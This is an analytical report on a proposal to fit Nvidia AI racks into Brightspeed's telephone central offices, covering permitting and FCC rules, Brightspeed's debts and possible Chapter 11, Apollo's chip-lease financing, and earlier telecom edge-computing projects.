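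Avoiding a public hearing could also increase opposition. Lack of openness is one of voters' main complaints about data centers, according to Thornton and Ford. If residents learned about the AI servers only after hearing the coolers, their town might pass a ban that covers later retrofits.

### The federal permitting law

On 3 December President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects but does little to help a retrofit get approved. The September draft left zoning, siting and building permits to state and local governments, according to The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), and nothing in accounts of the signed law suggests a change. In late November, the environmental group NRDC listed the benefits for data centers in the bill that Trump later signed, in *BAAJA Will Make It Easier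 and Faster to Build Data Centers*. Those benefits concern wetlands, gas pipelines and public land, which hardly matter to a room in an existing building.

As a broadband company, Brightspeed might benefit from the permitting law Trump signed, which exempts certain broadband projects from environmental review (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). If the exemption covers a backup fiber route to an isolated town, it could save some time on that route.

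The law's rules on electricity costs are more important. According to PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law, So Now Who Pays* (2026), utilities may not charge other customers for the added retail cost of serving a data center, including upgrades to local lines and substations. The data center's owner or operator must keep paying those costs even if it leaves early. A building that uses power its utility can already deliver might add little cost. But Nvidia could plausibly reach a gigawatt only with widespread upgrades, which the project would have to pay for.

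Nvidia's sites may not be exempt just because they are small. The September draft applied the retail rule to loads of 20 megawatts or more, and added together the loads of sites under common ownership or control. Three buildings at 7.7 megawatts each would exceed that threshold. If one company owned the AI servers in all of the buildings, the rule could cover the whole network.

Accounts of the final law differ on the threshold. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports a 20-megawatt threshold in the version that passed the Senate, while Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* finds no threshold in the law as signed. They may be describing different parts of the law, since the draft applied the 20-megawatt threshold to retail costs but set no minimum size in a separate section on long-distance transmission charges.

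The draft also excluded computers that are "ancillary" to a building with another main purpose. Brightspeed could try to claim this exclusion, since telephone service would remain in most of the buildings. The argument would be weak for servers that outside customers use and that draw many times more power than the telephone equipment.

### Duties to telephone customers

Brightspeed is the "incumbent" telephone company in its territory, the successor to the original local monopoly, and federal law gives incumbents extra obligations. It can rent out an empty room without asking the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate communications. But it needs the FCC's permission to discontinue, reduce or impair telephone service to a community, so it couldn't simply switch off a telephone exchange to free its electricity for AI.

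Replacing copper with fiber is easier, because customers keep their service. The FCC's longstanding rules require a company to give notice before it retires copper lines, though in July 2025 the agency proposed to drop most of those requirements. Looser rules would help Brightspeed empty its buildings sooner, but it would still need money for the fiber and have to move the remaining customers onto it.

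Rules for 911 service place stricter limits on the shared parts of a building. The FCC calls for 24 hours of backup power at full load in a central office that directly serves a 911 call center, and 72 hours in one with the switches that route emergency calls. Companies must certify each year that they meet these standards or explain what they do instead. AI racks would have to run without drawing on that backup power.

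### Rivals' space and state approval

Rival telephone companies may have a claim on the same rooms. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires incumbents to let competitors install equipment in their central offices, an arrangement called collocation. An incumbent can refuse if it has no space, but the competitor may then tour the building to check. FCC rules also require the incumbent to remove obsolete, unused equipment on request if that would make room.

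Nvidia couldn't use this right because it covers equipment that a telecom carrier needs to connect to the incumbent's network or use its lines, not servers that run AI models. An AI tenant would have to negotiate an ordinary lease, and a competing carrier could object if that lease took the last usable space or power. Such a dispute seems unlikely in small towns where few carriers want to rent space next to aging copper lines. In larger towns, Brightspeed would be wise to set aside some room for competitors before signing a lease.

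State law may also require approval for a lease. Pennsylvania, one of Brightspeed's 20 states, generally requires a utility to get a certificate from the state commission before it sells or leases property that is "used or useful" in public service. An emptied switch room might no longer meet that description, but the building's generator, cable vault and entrances would still serve telephone customers. Many other states have loosened their control of telephone companies, so some leases may need no state approval. If Brightspeed files for bankruptcy first, a judge would probably also have to approve any major lease.

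Leasing individual rooms would be simpler than selling whole buildings, because Brightspeed would keep control of the telephone equipment. A buyer would have to guarantee Brightspeed long-term space, power and access at all hours. Brightspeed has previously offered to sell central offices and rent back space, which suggests it considers such terms workable.

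## Who would pay, and Brightspeed's debts

Renting rooms to AI companies would not rescue Brightspeed. The company owes at least $11.6 billion, and if a tenth of the power in Nvidia's estimate is usable, the buildings might bring in between $24 million and $120 million a year. The chips would cost billions of dollars, which Brightspeed could not borrow. A more likely buyer is an investment vehicle run by Apollo, which has arranged to buy about $40 billion of Nvidia systems and lease them to SpaceX. If Brightspeed files for bankruptcy first, its lenders and a judge will also have a say.

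### Why Brightspeed is short of cash

Funds managed by Apollo paid $7.5 billion for Brightspeed in October 2022, according to Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised them. The funds planned to pay for new fiber mostly with borrowed money. Octus' *Apollo’s race to 5 million passings meets a $12.5B debt stack*, a credit analysis, estimates that Brightspeed has since burned through $5.6 billion while bringing fiber to 3 million locations. Myers, in *Brightspeed’s Wide Funding Gap Heightens RX Risk*, puts the original budget at $3 billion for 3.6 million locations and blames the overrun on competition for construction crews.

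Fewer customers than expected have bought the fiber service. Take-up was 17 percent by September 2026, according to Neenan, while Octus puts it near 20 percent. The purchase plan assumed an eventual 43 percent. Brightspeed also sells fiber for $49 a month, compared with $62.41 in the plan, because it competes with aggressively priced cable and with home internet service over T-Mobile's and Verizon's mobile networks. At 17 percent and $49, 3 million locations bring in about $300 million a year. At 43 percent and $62.41, they would bring in about $970 million.

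Brightspeed is losing copper customers faster than it is gaining fiber customers. The rating agency Moody's forecast that revenue would fall 11 percent in 2025 and another 6 percent in 2026, according to Myers. Myers's sources put Brightspeed's EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) near zero. Doug Dawson, in POTs and PANs, calls the company profitable and says it is doing well apart from its debts, but he gives no earnings figures. The prices of Brightspeed's loans suggest that investors are closer to Myers's view.

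Dawson puts Brightspeed's debt at $11.6 billion, while Octus counted $12.5 billion in March 2026. The known borrowings support a total near the lower figure. Loans from a 2024 restructuring, some older notes and a 2025 bond come to about $10.5 billion, and unpaid interest has probably added close to $1 billion.

Dawson also repeats a claim that Brightspeed is $3 billion short of the cash it needs to get through the debt payments due in 2027. Most of that is unlikely to be loan principal, because the large loans fall due in 2031 or later. Interest on $11.6 billion would be about $1 billion a year at an average rate of 9 percent, roughly in line with the loan terms. So the $3 billion probably also includes fiber construction and operating losses.

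Brightspeed could also run short of money in early 2027, based on Octus's figures. It spent $2.2 billion more than it took in during 2025, and at the end of March 2026 it had $2.2 billion left in cash and available credit. Octus expects that to last through the first quarter of 2027, when Nvidia hoped to start retrofits. Federal grants for rural broadband could make it last longer. Octus counts $861 million in grants, while Dawson gives $528 million for 183,000 locations. But Brightspeed has to build fiber to those locations in return, which Dawson says adds to the strain.

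### Which lenders come first

Brightspeed restructured its debts in 2024. Its secured lenders exchanged $4.82 billion of old debt for $3.71 billion of new debt, a loss of about 23 percent. The lenders and Apollo also provided $3.65 billion of new money. Reyes's *Brightspeed creditors take haircut in exchange but write big new money check* sets out the order in which the company would repay the new loans. All four groups of lenders have a "first lien", a first claim on the property pledged to them, but they have agreed to be repaid in turn.

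| Order of repayment | Debt in 2024 | Market price reported by Octus |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2.9 billion loan and $270 million credit line | 92.5 cents per dollar of loan |
| Second | $2.486 billion loan | 67 cents |
| Third | $500 million loan at 14 percent interest | Not given |
| Fourth | $1.475 billion loan | Not given |

In August 2025 Brightspeed planned to add a $1.65 billion bond at 10.5 percent interest to the first group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apollo’s Brightspeed Seeks More Financing for Fiber Buildout* (2025). Another $1.2 billion of notes have no collateral. A subsidiary called Embarq issued them long before Apollo's purchase, and their holders have fought Brightspeed and Apollo in court.

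The price of 67 cents implies that investors doubt the second group will be repaid in full. If they are right, the third and fourth groups would get little, and Apollo's ownership stake would be worth almost nothing. Apollo might still recover some of what it lent in 2024.

The 2024 deal delayed Brightspeed's debt problem but did not solve it. S&P Global Ratings' *Connect Holding II LLC (Brightspeed) Upgraded To 'CCC+' After Debt Restructuring* (2024) raised the company's credit rating but still called its debts unsustainable. For the first 18 months, Brightspeed could add the interest on the second group's loan to the balance, but since early 2026 it has had to pay that interest in cash.

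Brightspeed has tried to borrow against its best assets. In December 2025 it asked Georgia's utility regulator to let it move fiber, network equipment and some customer contracts into a separate unit, which would pledge them as security for up to $2 billion of new notes. 9fin, a credit news service, reports that such notes would lower the existing lenders' priority for repayment without paying off their term loans. 9fin's sources called this Apollo's only workable way to raise the money. By the end of October 2026 Brightspeed was still struggling to find investors.

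Brightspeed's *Application and Notice* does not list buildings among the assets the company wanted to move. If the plan went ahead, the telephone buildings would probably stay with the older companies that run the copper service. An AI operator might then rent a room from one Brightspeed company and fiber from another, each with its own lenders.

### Apollo's chip deals

Apollo's role as a chip buyer is well documented because SpaceX disclosed the deal in a regulatory filing. Sriram's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* reports that an Apollo affiliate will buy the equipment and lease it to SpaceX, with about $40 billion in total principal payments. In the filing, SpaceX describes a binding commitment to sign a lease and warns that the deal might not close, according to Infobae's *SpaceX alquilará chips de Nvidia por USD 40.000 millones* (2026). The financing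 later grew to $44 billion, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX secures $44 billion funding deal*.

Much of the money comes from investors in the deal's notes, including funds or accounts that BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and KKR manage or advise, so calling Apollo the buyer is a simplification.

The number of racks is less certain than the sum. The price of $8 million per rack is based on the 5,000 racks, with 360,000 GPUs, that Tom's Hardware reports. But the lenders have not disclosed how many processors the deal covers or what each one costs, according to TechRadar. If the total is $44 billion, the same number of racks would work out to $8.8 million each. The racks alone may cost less, because the deal also covers related data center equipment.

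These chips are unlikely to end up in Brightspeed's buildings, despite speculation in Tom's Hardware. SpaceX plans to install them in its own computing sites, with deliveries in the first half of 2027. Apollo would probably need to place another order for the telephone buildings, unless SpaceX wanted to rent space in them.

Apollo has done this kind of deal more than once. According to Infobae, Apollo and Blackstone led a $36 billion deal earlier in 2026 to buy processors and lease them to Anthropic, with backing from the chip company Broadcom.

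### How a chip lease works

In the SpaceX deal, each batch of equipment has its own lease, which starts on delivery. Every quarter SpaceX pays a twentieth of the financed cost, plus fixed interest on the remaining balance and some ongoing expenses. The $40 billion covers only the principal.

For a rack financed at $8 million, SpaceX would repay $400,000 of principal each quarter. The largest group of notes in the deal yields about 8.26 percent, so 8.25 percent is a reasonable guess for the lease's interest rate. At that rate, interest would be about $160,000 in the first full quarter and fall to almost nothing by the end of the lease. Total interest would be about $1.6 million per rack, or nearly $8 billion on the full $40 billion.

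SpaceX bears most of the risk that the chips lose value, because its 20 payments cover their full cost regardless of their resale value. The investors lose money only if SpaceX stops paying. Suppose it stopped after eight payments, when $4.8 million of principal remained on each rack. If newer chips had driven the price of a used rack down to $3 million, the investors would lose $1.8 million per rack, plus the cost of recovering and selling it. Holders of subordinated notes would take losses before holders of senior notes.

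Apollo could do the same for racks in Brightspeed's buildings, but investors would want a user that looked certain to keep paying for five years. SpaceX has an investment-grade credit rating and revenue from rockets and satellite internet. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, says lenders have largely stopped financing AI cloud companies that don't have much other income, and predicts that more than 200 of them will go bankrupt or merge. These companies compete with SpaceX for chips and customers, so Musk has an interest in that view, but if he is right about lenders, Apollo would probably prefer a large AI developer to a small cloud startup. Brightspeed itself would be very unlikely to qualify as the user.

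### What Nvidia gains

Under a lease, Nvidia would normally collect the purchase price around delivery, while the user pays over five years. Nvidia can therefore sell to companies that couldn't or wouldn't pay up front, and the investors take the risk of default.

Apollo is also one of six firms that signed memorandums of understanding with Nvidia to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI computing, according to TeckNexus' *The Capital Behind the Compute* (2026). The others are BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Network World's *Nvidia*, a running page of company news, describes the money as a way for customers to buy Nvidia's chips on credit. A memorandum of understanding usually records an intention, so the $500 billion is best read as a target. No report connects the program to Brightspeed, but the program gives Nvidia and Apollo an existing way to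 pay for the racks.

Nvidia might have to take on some risk to attract lenders to small, unproven sites. In June, Network World reported that OpenAI was in talks to lease a proposed campus in Ohio, and that the deal could include financial backing from Nvidia. If Nvidia similarly guaranteed payments at Brightspeed's sites, it would share the loss when a user defaulted.

Nvidia also has a reason to show investors that its chips can be used outside new data center campuses. On the day The Information published its story, Nvidia's shares fell 9 percent, their worst day since January 2025, as fears of new data center rules pushed down chip stocks generally, according to Ashraf.

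### Possible deals for the buildings

| Deal | What Brightspeed would get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rent out bare rooms | A small, steady rent | The tenant has to pay for the conversion |
| Rent out finished data center space | A much higher rent | Brightspeed would have to borrow for the conversion |
| Sell the buildings and rent back space | Cash at once | Brightspeed would pay rent for its telephone equipment, and lenders could claim the cash |
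| Take a share of AI revenue | More money if demand stays strong | The income could arrive late or shrink as chips get cheaper to rent |

Given its finances, Brightspeed can realistically choose only deals in which someone else pays for the conversion. Selling the buildings would raise cash fastest, but probably not much. AT&T sold 74 central offices for $850 million, or about $65 a square foot. If Brightspeed's 130 buildings averaged 38,000 square feet, the same price would bring in about $320 million, roughly a tenth of the reported $3 billion shortfall. Buildings with several megawatts of spare power could sell for more, which is one reason for Brightspeed to measure the power before agreeing to a price.

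If the buyer of the chips were a cloud company or an AI developer rather than an Apollo investment vehicle, Apollo would have no direct stake in the racks, but its funds would still own Brightspeed, the landlord.

Ashraf names SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as possible users, but none is known to have discussed the plan with Nvidia or Apollo. Anthropic is perhaps the most plausible. It is looking for power in old buildings, has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to leases, and calls server shortages one of its main business risks. Apollo already finances chips for it.

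### What the chips would cost and the rooms might earn

At $8 million per rack, the 2,200 racks in Tom's Hardware's estimate would cost about $17.6 billion, and 5,000 racks would cost $40 billion. The 2,940 racks in the middle estimate for a full gigawatt would cost about $23.5 billion. These totals assume that enough power is available.

Data center landlords usually charge by the kilowatt of computing capacity. No asking rent for Brightspeed's buildings is public, so the estimates here use an illustrative $150 per kilowatt per month. Renting out a full gigawatt at that rate would bring in $1.8 billion a year. At a PUE of 1.5, though, only 667 megawatts would be available for tenants' computers, reducing annual rent to $1.2 billion.

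That rent is for finished space, with power equipment and cooling installed. Land and the building's shell make up perhaps a fifth of the cost of a new data center, so $30 per kilowatt is a reasonable guess for the rent on a bare room with a grid connection.

| Share of Nvidia's gigawatt that is usable | Racks | Cost of racks | Yearly rent, finished space | Yearly rent, bare rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
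| All | 2,940 | $23.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $240 million |
| A quarter | 730 | $5.8 billion | $300 million | $60 million |
| A tenth | 290 | $2.3 billion | $120 million | $24 million |

The last row is the most realistic, and may still be too optimistic. At a tenth of a gigawatt, the rent for bare rooms would cover about eight days of Brightspeed's interest. Doubling the rent per kilowatt would raise that to 17 days. Finished space would bring in more rent, $120 million a year, but preparing 67 megawatts at $14 million per megawatt would cost about $930 million. Paying that back would take nearly eight years, even with no running costs.

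Brightspeed might be able to negotiate more than this, because rent is a small part of what a rack costs. A leased rack would cost about $1.9 million a year including interest, plus about $240,000 for electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and $410,000 for finished space. The bare room accounts for about $80,000, or 3 percent of the total.

A user in a hurry could afford to pay several times as much. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said the company recovers its AI investments in less than a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo*. If an $8 million rack in a telephone building earned back its price that quickly, each month's delay would cost its user at least $670,000, about eight times the yearly rent for the bare room.

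Johnsen was promoting a deal, and few companies are likely to earn so much from a rack. But even if each rack did bring in $8 million a year and Brightspeed received a tenth of it, its share from 290 racks would be about $230 million a year, less than a quarter of its yearly interest. The proposal could be worthwhile for Brightspeed on those terms, but the company would still need to restructure its debts.

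### What Chapter 11 would change

Brightspeed has hired PJT Partners, an investment bank that advises on restructurings, and the first and second groups of lenders each have their own lawyers and bankers.

If Brightspeed files under Chapter 11, its creditors will have to stop trying to collect their debts or seize its property while it negotiates a plan to reduce what it owes. It can keep selling broadband without a judge's approval, but it needs that approval for deals outside its ordinary business, which would almost certainly include selling buildings or leasing dozens of them to an AI company. Creditors can object to such a deal, for example because the price is too low.

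Brightspeed's lenders would have a strong claim on the proceeds of any sale. In a typical bankruptcy sale, the buyer gets the property free of old debts, and the lenders have a claim on the sale money instead. Secured loans often cover most of a borrower's property, but it has not been reported whether Brightspeed's lenders hold mortgages on the 130 buildings. If they do, they could demand the sale money, leaving none for fiber construction.

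A judge would probably also want evidence that nobody else would pay more. When the fiber company Everstream went through Chapter 11 in 2025, bidding opened at $285 million and Bluebird Fiber won the auction at $384.6 million, according to ElevenFlo. Even that was far less than Everstream's secured debt of more than $1 billion. Nvidia's partner could also have to bid against other companies for Brightspeed's best-powered buildings.

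If an AI operator leased space from Brightspeed before a Chapter 11 filing, Brightspeed could later reject the lease, because Chapter 11 lets a company reject contracts it no longer wants. A tenant can usually stay in the building after a rejection, but the landlord can stop providing services promised in the lease. Losing those services could be almost as bad as eviction for an operator that relied on Brightspeed for power equipment, security and fiber. The operator might prefer to wait until after a filing and sign a lease with the court's approval.

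Waiting for a Brightspeed bankruptcy case to end could delay the project by months. Everstream filed for bankruptcy in May 2025, and the court confirmed its plan in November. At that pace, a Brightspeed case that began in December 2026 would end around June 2027. A judge could approve a lease sooner, perhaps within several weeks if the major creditors supported it, but the lease would still need any required state approvals.

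Apollo's position would be the most contentious part of such a deal. An Apollo vehicle that owned the chips would want to pay as little rent as possible, against the interests of Brightspeed's creditors. If it paid $100 per kilowatt a month instead of $150 for 67 megawatts of finished space, it would save $40 million a year, and the creditors would lose most of the benefit of the project. Courts look closely at deals between a bankrupt company and its owner. Brightspeed could reduce the risk of a challenge by having independent directors negotiate the lease and seeking offers from companies unconnected to Apollo.

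The creditors already have reason to be suspicious, because the fiber-backed notes that Apollo considered would have weakened their claims. But Apollo has also lent money to Brightspeed, so it too has some interest in a high rent.

Apollo may not own Brightspeed for much longer. Octus reports that Apollo wants to expand the fiber network and sell the company, but Octus considers a restructuring more likely. When U.S. TelePacific, another telecom company, went bankrupt, it canceled an auction for lack of qualified bids. Its bankruptcy plan then gave it new owners and wiped out the old owners' equity, according to Bondoro's *U.S. TelePacific Corp*. If Brightspeed's lenders took it over in a similar restructuring, Nvidia would have to negotiate with them. They would have no stake in Apollo's chip business, but Brightspeed would be a safer landlord with less debt to service.

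## What earlier and parallel small-site projects show

Telephone companies have tried for more than ten years to use their local buildings for general computing but have earned little from it. Ziply Fiber is the closest precedent for the Brightspeed proposal, because it has converted central offices and found tenants, but those tenants run ordinary air-cooled servers. Most of the small-site AI projects announced in 2026 use far smaller machines than Vera Rubin racks, and few have paying customers yet.

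### Early attempts to put computing in central offices

The best-known attempt began in 2015, when AT&T and ON.Lab, a nonprofit software lab, introduced CORD, short for Central Office Re-architected as a Datacenter. AT&T had 4,000 to 5,000 central offices, each serving 10,000 to 100,000 customers, according to *CORD Presentation at ONS* (Peterson, 2015). Over about 50 years, these offices had filled with specialized equipment from many manufacturers. AT&T and ON.Lab (2015) proposed replacing that equipment with ordinary servers and cheap switches running open-source software. For example, a server in the central office could do much of the work of a customer's home router, so AT&T could add parental controls without sending out a new device.

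CORD was meant to make telephone networks cheaper to run and to bring in money from new services. Its backers later focused more on processing data near users, for services such as self-driving cars and virtual reality, according to Telecompetitor's *ONF Exec*. Later versions also let customers rent nearby computing power for their own applications, according to *A Survey on Edge Computing Systems and Tools* (2019). But four years after the launch, network operators were still testing the system.

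Parts of CORD survive. *Optical Networks and Interconnects* (2023) describes two descendants: SEBA, a lighter version for home broadband, and Aether, which combines private 5G networks with local computing. *GENIO* (2025) says CORD and SEBA manage networks efficiently but lack the computing features needed to run other applications, which suggests that the rental idea made little progress.

Meanwhile, telephone companies were selling their conventional data centers. Verizon sold about 24 to the data center company Equinix in 2016 for $3.6 billion, and Bell Canada sold Equinix about 25 in 2020 for $780 million, according to BeBeez. AT&T sold its data center business to the investment firm Brookfield. Most Western telephone companies sold their data centers only a few years before the pandemic and the AI boom sharply raised the value of such sites, according to the trade magazine DCD. Verizon's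 data centers sold for an average of $150 million each, compared with about $11.5 million for each central office AT&T sold in 2025.

The companies also experimented with "edge computing", which means renting out computers close to the people or machines that use them. These projects stayed small:

- AT&T announced a network of edge data centers in central offices and at cell towers in 2017. Its later sale of 74 underused central offices suggests that it didn't need most of that space.
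- Verizon hosted Amazon's cloud servers at 17 sites, and Vodafone opened about four, according to STL Partners' *Edge computing challenges*.
- The cable company Cox opened 30 sites, then closed the business in 2024 and moved them into its private cellular division.
- Ericsson's Edge Gravity, which offered telephone companies a ready-made edge network, missed its internal targets and closed, as TelecomTV's *Ericsson's Edge Gravity drops out of favour* reports.
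- MobiledgeX, which made software for telephone companies' edge sites, worked well in trials but kept changing its mind about who would pay, according to Edge Industry Review's *MobiledgeX acquisition shows hope for edge ecosystem nurturers*. Google eventually bought it.

### Why edge computing disappointed

The main problem was that few customers needed small sites. McClelland writes in *The Telco Edge* that large cloud data centers, and smaller ones in major cities, were good enough for most purposes. Few applications needed a response from the network in under 10 milliseconds, and factories that did could install a computer on site. Software developers also preferred a cloud company with worldwide coverage to a telephone company that covered only part of one country. McClelland works for Ericsson, which sells network equipment and would benefit from a boom in edge computing, so the admission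 is fairly convincing.

High fixed costs at each site made the shortage of customers worse. STL Partners also says central offices are complicated to reuse, because racks may not fit without further building work. A company that opened hundreds of sites risked leaving most of them underused. If it opened only a few, they would hardly be closer to customers than an existing data center in the nearest city.

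Nvidia's head of telecom, Ronnie Vasishta, told DCD that telephone companies had "burnt fingers" from their data center ventures. He argued that AI had changed the business because companies now need GPUs to train and run models.

### Ziply Fiber's converted central offices

Ziply offers space in more than 200 central offices in Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Montana. About eight were ready for tenants at launch, with racks, cooling and backup power installed. Telecompetitor's *Ziply Fiber Colocation* reports that Ziply had already customized seven for businesses. The rest were available for conversion but had not yet been built out.

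The building that once served 98,000 phone lines has room for 75 racks and 500 kilowatts of spare power, or 6.7 kilowatts per rack. Ziply's racks usually draw 5 to 7 kilowatts, though some reach 18. A single Vera Rubin rack with its cooling would use about two thirds of the building's spare power. Ziply Fiber's marketing for the service, *Colocation that starts on the network, not next to it*, recommends it for customers with one to ten cabinets. Ten cabinets at 7 kilowatts each would draw 70 kilowatts, less than a third of what one Vera Rubin rack needs.

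Ziply's tenants include local businesses, governments, other network companies and "a hyperscale company or two", according to Fierce Network's *Ziply turns old central offices into data centers*. One of the largest early deals was in a town Ziply had left off its original list because it expected no demand there. A government customer wanted space with unusually long battery life. Demand for ordinary server space may exist in some unlikely Brightspeed towns too.

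AI has helped Ziply indirectly. John van Oppen, its head of networks, says AI companies have been taking up space in conventional data centers and pushing smaller customers out. Ziply rents to those smaller customers. Its success is good evidence that a telephone company can find tenants for old central offices, but only weak evidence that AI companies want to rent space there.

Ziply paid for the work with its own money and treated it as a by-product of its switch to fiber, which had already emptied the rooms. A staff of about 30 maintains the cooling and generators, and contractors do most of the construction. The main electrical job has been adding AC power. Ziply estimates that replacing its buildings would cost several billion dollars, but the accounts of the business don't give its rental income.

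The buildings are also reliable. Every site has at least five days of fuel, and nine or ten ran on generators through power cuts of five or six days after a storm in November 2022. But in a building that normally draws 100 kilowatts, adding one Vera Rubin rack with cooling would make five days of fuel last little more than one.

Companies have had mixed results with old telecom buildings. Lumen rents out space in some of its central offices, and Brightspeed already offers server space in its buildings, but Cogent has put its largest sites up for sale.

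Ziply's parent company, Bell Canada, chose a different kind of site for AI. After agreeing to buy Ziply, it announced six new data centers in British Columbia with 500 megawatts of hydroelectric power. Two of the data centers are for the AI chip company Groq.

### The AI grids of 2026

Nvidia's AI grid partners announced their projects in March 2026, and AT&T was the closest to a working service. It was running Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs at six regional data centers managed by the network equipment maker Cisco, according to ABI Research's *NVIDIA Launches AI Grid Initiative with AT&T, Comcast, and Other Major Telcos*. The GPUs analyze security video, a service AT&T tested for six months in a Dallas entertainment district and then extended to cities and transportation departments. TanMar, an oilfield services company in Louisiana, is trying it to read license plates and detect intruders, according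 to Fierce Network's *Nvidia GTC*.

AT&T decided against putting GPUs at cell towers for now. In June, one of its managers said that customers were starting to ask for local AI computing, but that AT&T hadn't yet made it a standard product, according to Fierce Network's *The telco edge opportunity is real(ly complicated)*.

Comcast has about 200 locations that could hold GPUs. It is running field trials of household-level advertising, an automated receptionist for small businesses, and online gaming. It has also published the most detailed performance results of any partner, from a test that ran a small voice model on four GPUs, either in one central cluster or at four separate sites. Personal AI, which made the model, says the four-site setup produced about 23,000 tokens a second with 100 simultaneous calls and 42,000 with 500.

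*Telcos Monetizing Digital Fabric for AI* (Washburn, 2026) reports that the distributed version responded 54 milliseconds sooner than the central cluster under normal load, a 13 percent improvement. That implies about 415 milliseconds for the central cluster and 360 for the distributed one, both within the 500-millisecond limit for natural conversation. The larger benefit was that the distributed GPUs could handle more calls within that limit. They processed 2.1 times as many tokens as the central cluster under normal load and 4.1 times as many during a surge.

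Nvidia reports that this made each token 52.8 percent cheaper under normal load and 76.1 percent cheaper during the surge. These savings are almost exactly what the higher throughput would produce at equal cost, since hardware that does 2.1 times the work for the same money costs about 48 percent as much per token. The comparison therefore seems to assume a GPU costs the same to house and maintain at a small site as in a central cluster. If the small site cost 50 percent more, the normal-load saving would fall to about 29 percent. For work without a strict time limit, the central cluster could run closer to full capacity, and most of the advantage would disappear.

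The other US partners had less to show:

- Spectrum, the brand of the cable company Charter, has more than 1,000 edge sites. It demonstrated a service that lets film studios create computer graphics on GPUs in its network.
- T-Mobile is exploring the use of cell sites and switching offices. Several software companies are testing traffic monitoring, utility inspection and similar services on its network.
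- Akamai, which delivers websites and video for other companies, has made the largest commitment. It plans to add thousands of GPUs to a network of 4,400 locations, but its AI service started in October 2025 with only 20 target locations.

Washburn, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, concludes that the partners are still working out what would attract paying customers, and that good alternatives exist for each of Nvidia's showcase uses. Delivery robots, for instance, move at only 3 to 5 miles an hour and can tolerate some delay. Spectrum, one of the partners, hosts a copy of Washburn's report on its website.

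### What the 100-gigawatt claim rests on

On Nvidia's blog, Atri gives the company's estimate that about 100,000 telecom sites have more than 100 gigawatts of spare power, but doesn't give a source or calculation for either figure.

Figures from actual networks point to a lower total. Spectrum says its sites have "hundreds of megawatts" in total, an average of less than one megawatt each. Ziply's figures imply an average of 0.12 to 0.5 megawatts, assuming its "hundreds" of smaller sites number 200 and its five largest have no more than 5 megawatts each. If all 100,000 sites had the same average as Ziply's, they would have 12 to 50 gigawatts.

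Nvidia's number is possible as a distant goal, because "over time" allows for upgrades and for power that companies will save as they remove old equipment. But it is weak evidence of what is ready now. According to BeBeez, STL Partners counted just over 800 edge data centers in telecom networks worldwide in 2025 and predicted up to 1,800 by 2028, which is less than 2 percent of Nvidia's 100,000 sites.

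### Substations, houses and cell towers

Nvidia is also part of a project with sites about as large as Nvidia's estimate for Brightspeed's buildings. In February 2026 it joined the electric utility research institute EPRI, the warehouse owner Prologis and the data center builder InfraPartners in a study of sites with 5 to 20 megawatts each, as Capacity (2026) reports. The partners look for utility substations with spare capacity and put the data centers at or near them. They wanted at least five pilot sites in development by the end of 2026, according to Latitude Media's *EPRI, NVIDIA, Prologis and InfraPartners announce collaboration to produce smaller data centers*.

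The plan has since grown to about 25 sites at five utilities, with construction due to start in late 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Grid flexibility and distributed inference data centers*. Together the sites would have between 125 and 500 megawatts. Power companies build their systems for the few hours of highest demand, so much of the capacity is idle the rest of the time. During those hours, a site could reduce its power use by sending its AI requests to another substation's data center. The partners expect to need this only 0.1 percent of the time, or about nine hours a year.

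The same approach could help Brightspeed get more power from a busy local line, if the utility agreed. But it works best when the sites peak at different times, and a heat wave across the South could strain the grids of many Brightspeed towns on the same afternoon.

Span, which makes smart electrical panels, wants to use spare electrical capacity in houses to run liquid-cooled RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. The GPUs would sit in refrigerator-like outdoor units, and homeowners would get cheaper electricity and internet access in return. Ars Technica's *The newest AI boom pitch* (2026) reported in May that Span had begun pilot tests and planned a trial at 100 homes that year. Span's partners are Nvidia and the homebuilder PulteGroup, according to Network World.

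Available Infrastructure, which has the most ambitious timetable, plans to spend $5 billion on 1,000 small data centers in 100 US cities by the end of 2026, each with up to 48 GPUs, according to Network World's *Available’s $5B Project Qestrel* (2026). It would build them at telecom sites through a partnership with Crown Castle, which owns and leases cell towers. Strata Expanse, which sets up AI data centers, will use the computers.

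In March, Available said some sites were running but wouldn't say how many, and it expected to have sites in 30 cities by early July. Starting from nearly zero, it would have had to open about 3.5 sites a day for the rest of the year to reach its goal of 1,000. Until Available publishes a count, that number is best treated as an ambition. Crown Castle has also sold its fiber business to Zayo (Casper, 2026, *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*), so Available may have to get tower sites from one company and fiber from another.

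### How Brightspeed compares

| Project | Size of each site | Computers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziply Fiber | Mostly 0.05 to 0.3 MW of spare power, a few sites above 1 MW | Tenants' own air-cooled servers | Businesses, governments and network companies |
| AT&T | Six regional data centers | RTX PRO 6000 | Public agencies, plus a pilot with TanMar |
| Comcast | One GPU per site in the published test | RTX PRO 6000 | Field trials |
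| Spectrum | Under 1 MW of spare power on average | RTX PRO 6000 | Demonstration for film studios |
| Substation project | 5 to 20 MW | Nvidia GPUs | Aimed at logistics, health care, finance and public services |
| Span | A unit beside a house | RTX PRO 6000 | Trial planned |
| Available | Up to 48 GPUs | Model not given | Strata Expanse |
| Brightspeed proposal | 7.7 MW on average, by Nvidia's estimate | Vera Rubin NVL72 | None known |

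The proposal would put substation-sized power demands into buildings that probably resemble Ziply's. An RTX PRO 6000 draws at most 600 watts, while one Vera Rubin rack draws about as much power as 380 of them. Comcast's test is therefore useful evidence about routing calls between sites, but not about cooling or powering a Vera Rubin rack in an old building.

### Whether scarce power makes small sites worthwhile

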